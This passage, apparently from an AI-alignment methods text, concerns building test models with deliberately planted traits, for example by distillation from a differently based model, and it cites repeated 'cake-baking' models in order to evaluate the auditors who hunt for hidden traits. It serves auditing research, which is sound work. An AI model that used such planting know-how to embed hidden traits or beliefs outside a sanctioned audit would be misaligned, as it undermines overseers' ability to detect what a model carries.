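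A developer should therefore plant each trait in at least two ways, including distillation from a model with a different base, and check that the trait appears equally often in each version. The developer should keep the results for each version separate, since an average could hide a blind spot that appears with only one of them. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the cake-baking models with different orders of training data and found little change. On a limited budget, varying the planting method is therefore better than repeating the same one. The auditors still need repeats, because nobody has measured how much auditors with the same training differ, and the number of repeats required depends mostly on that variation.
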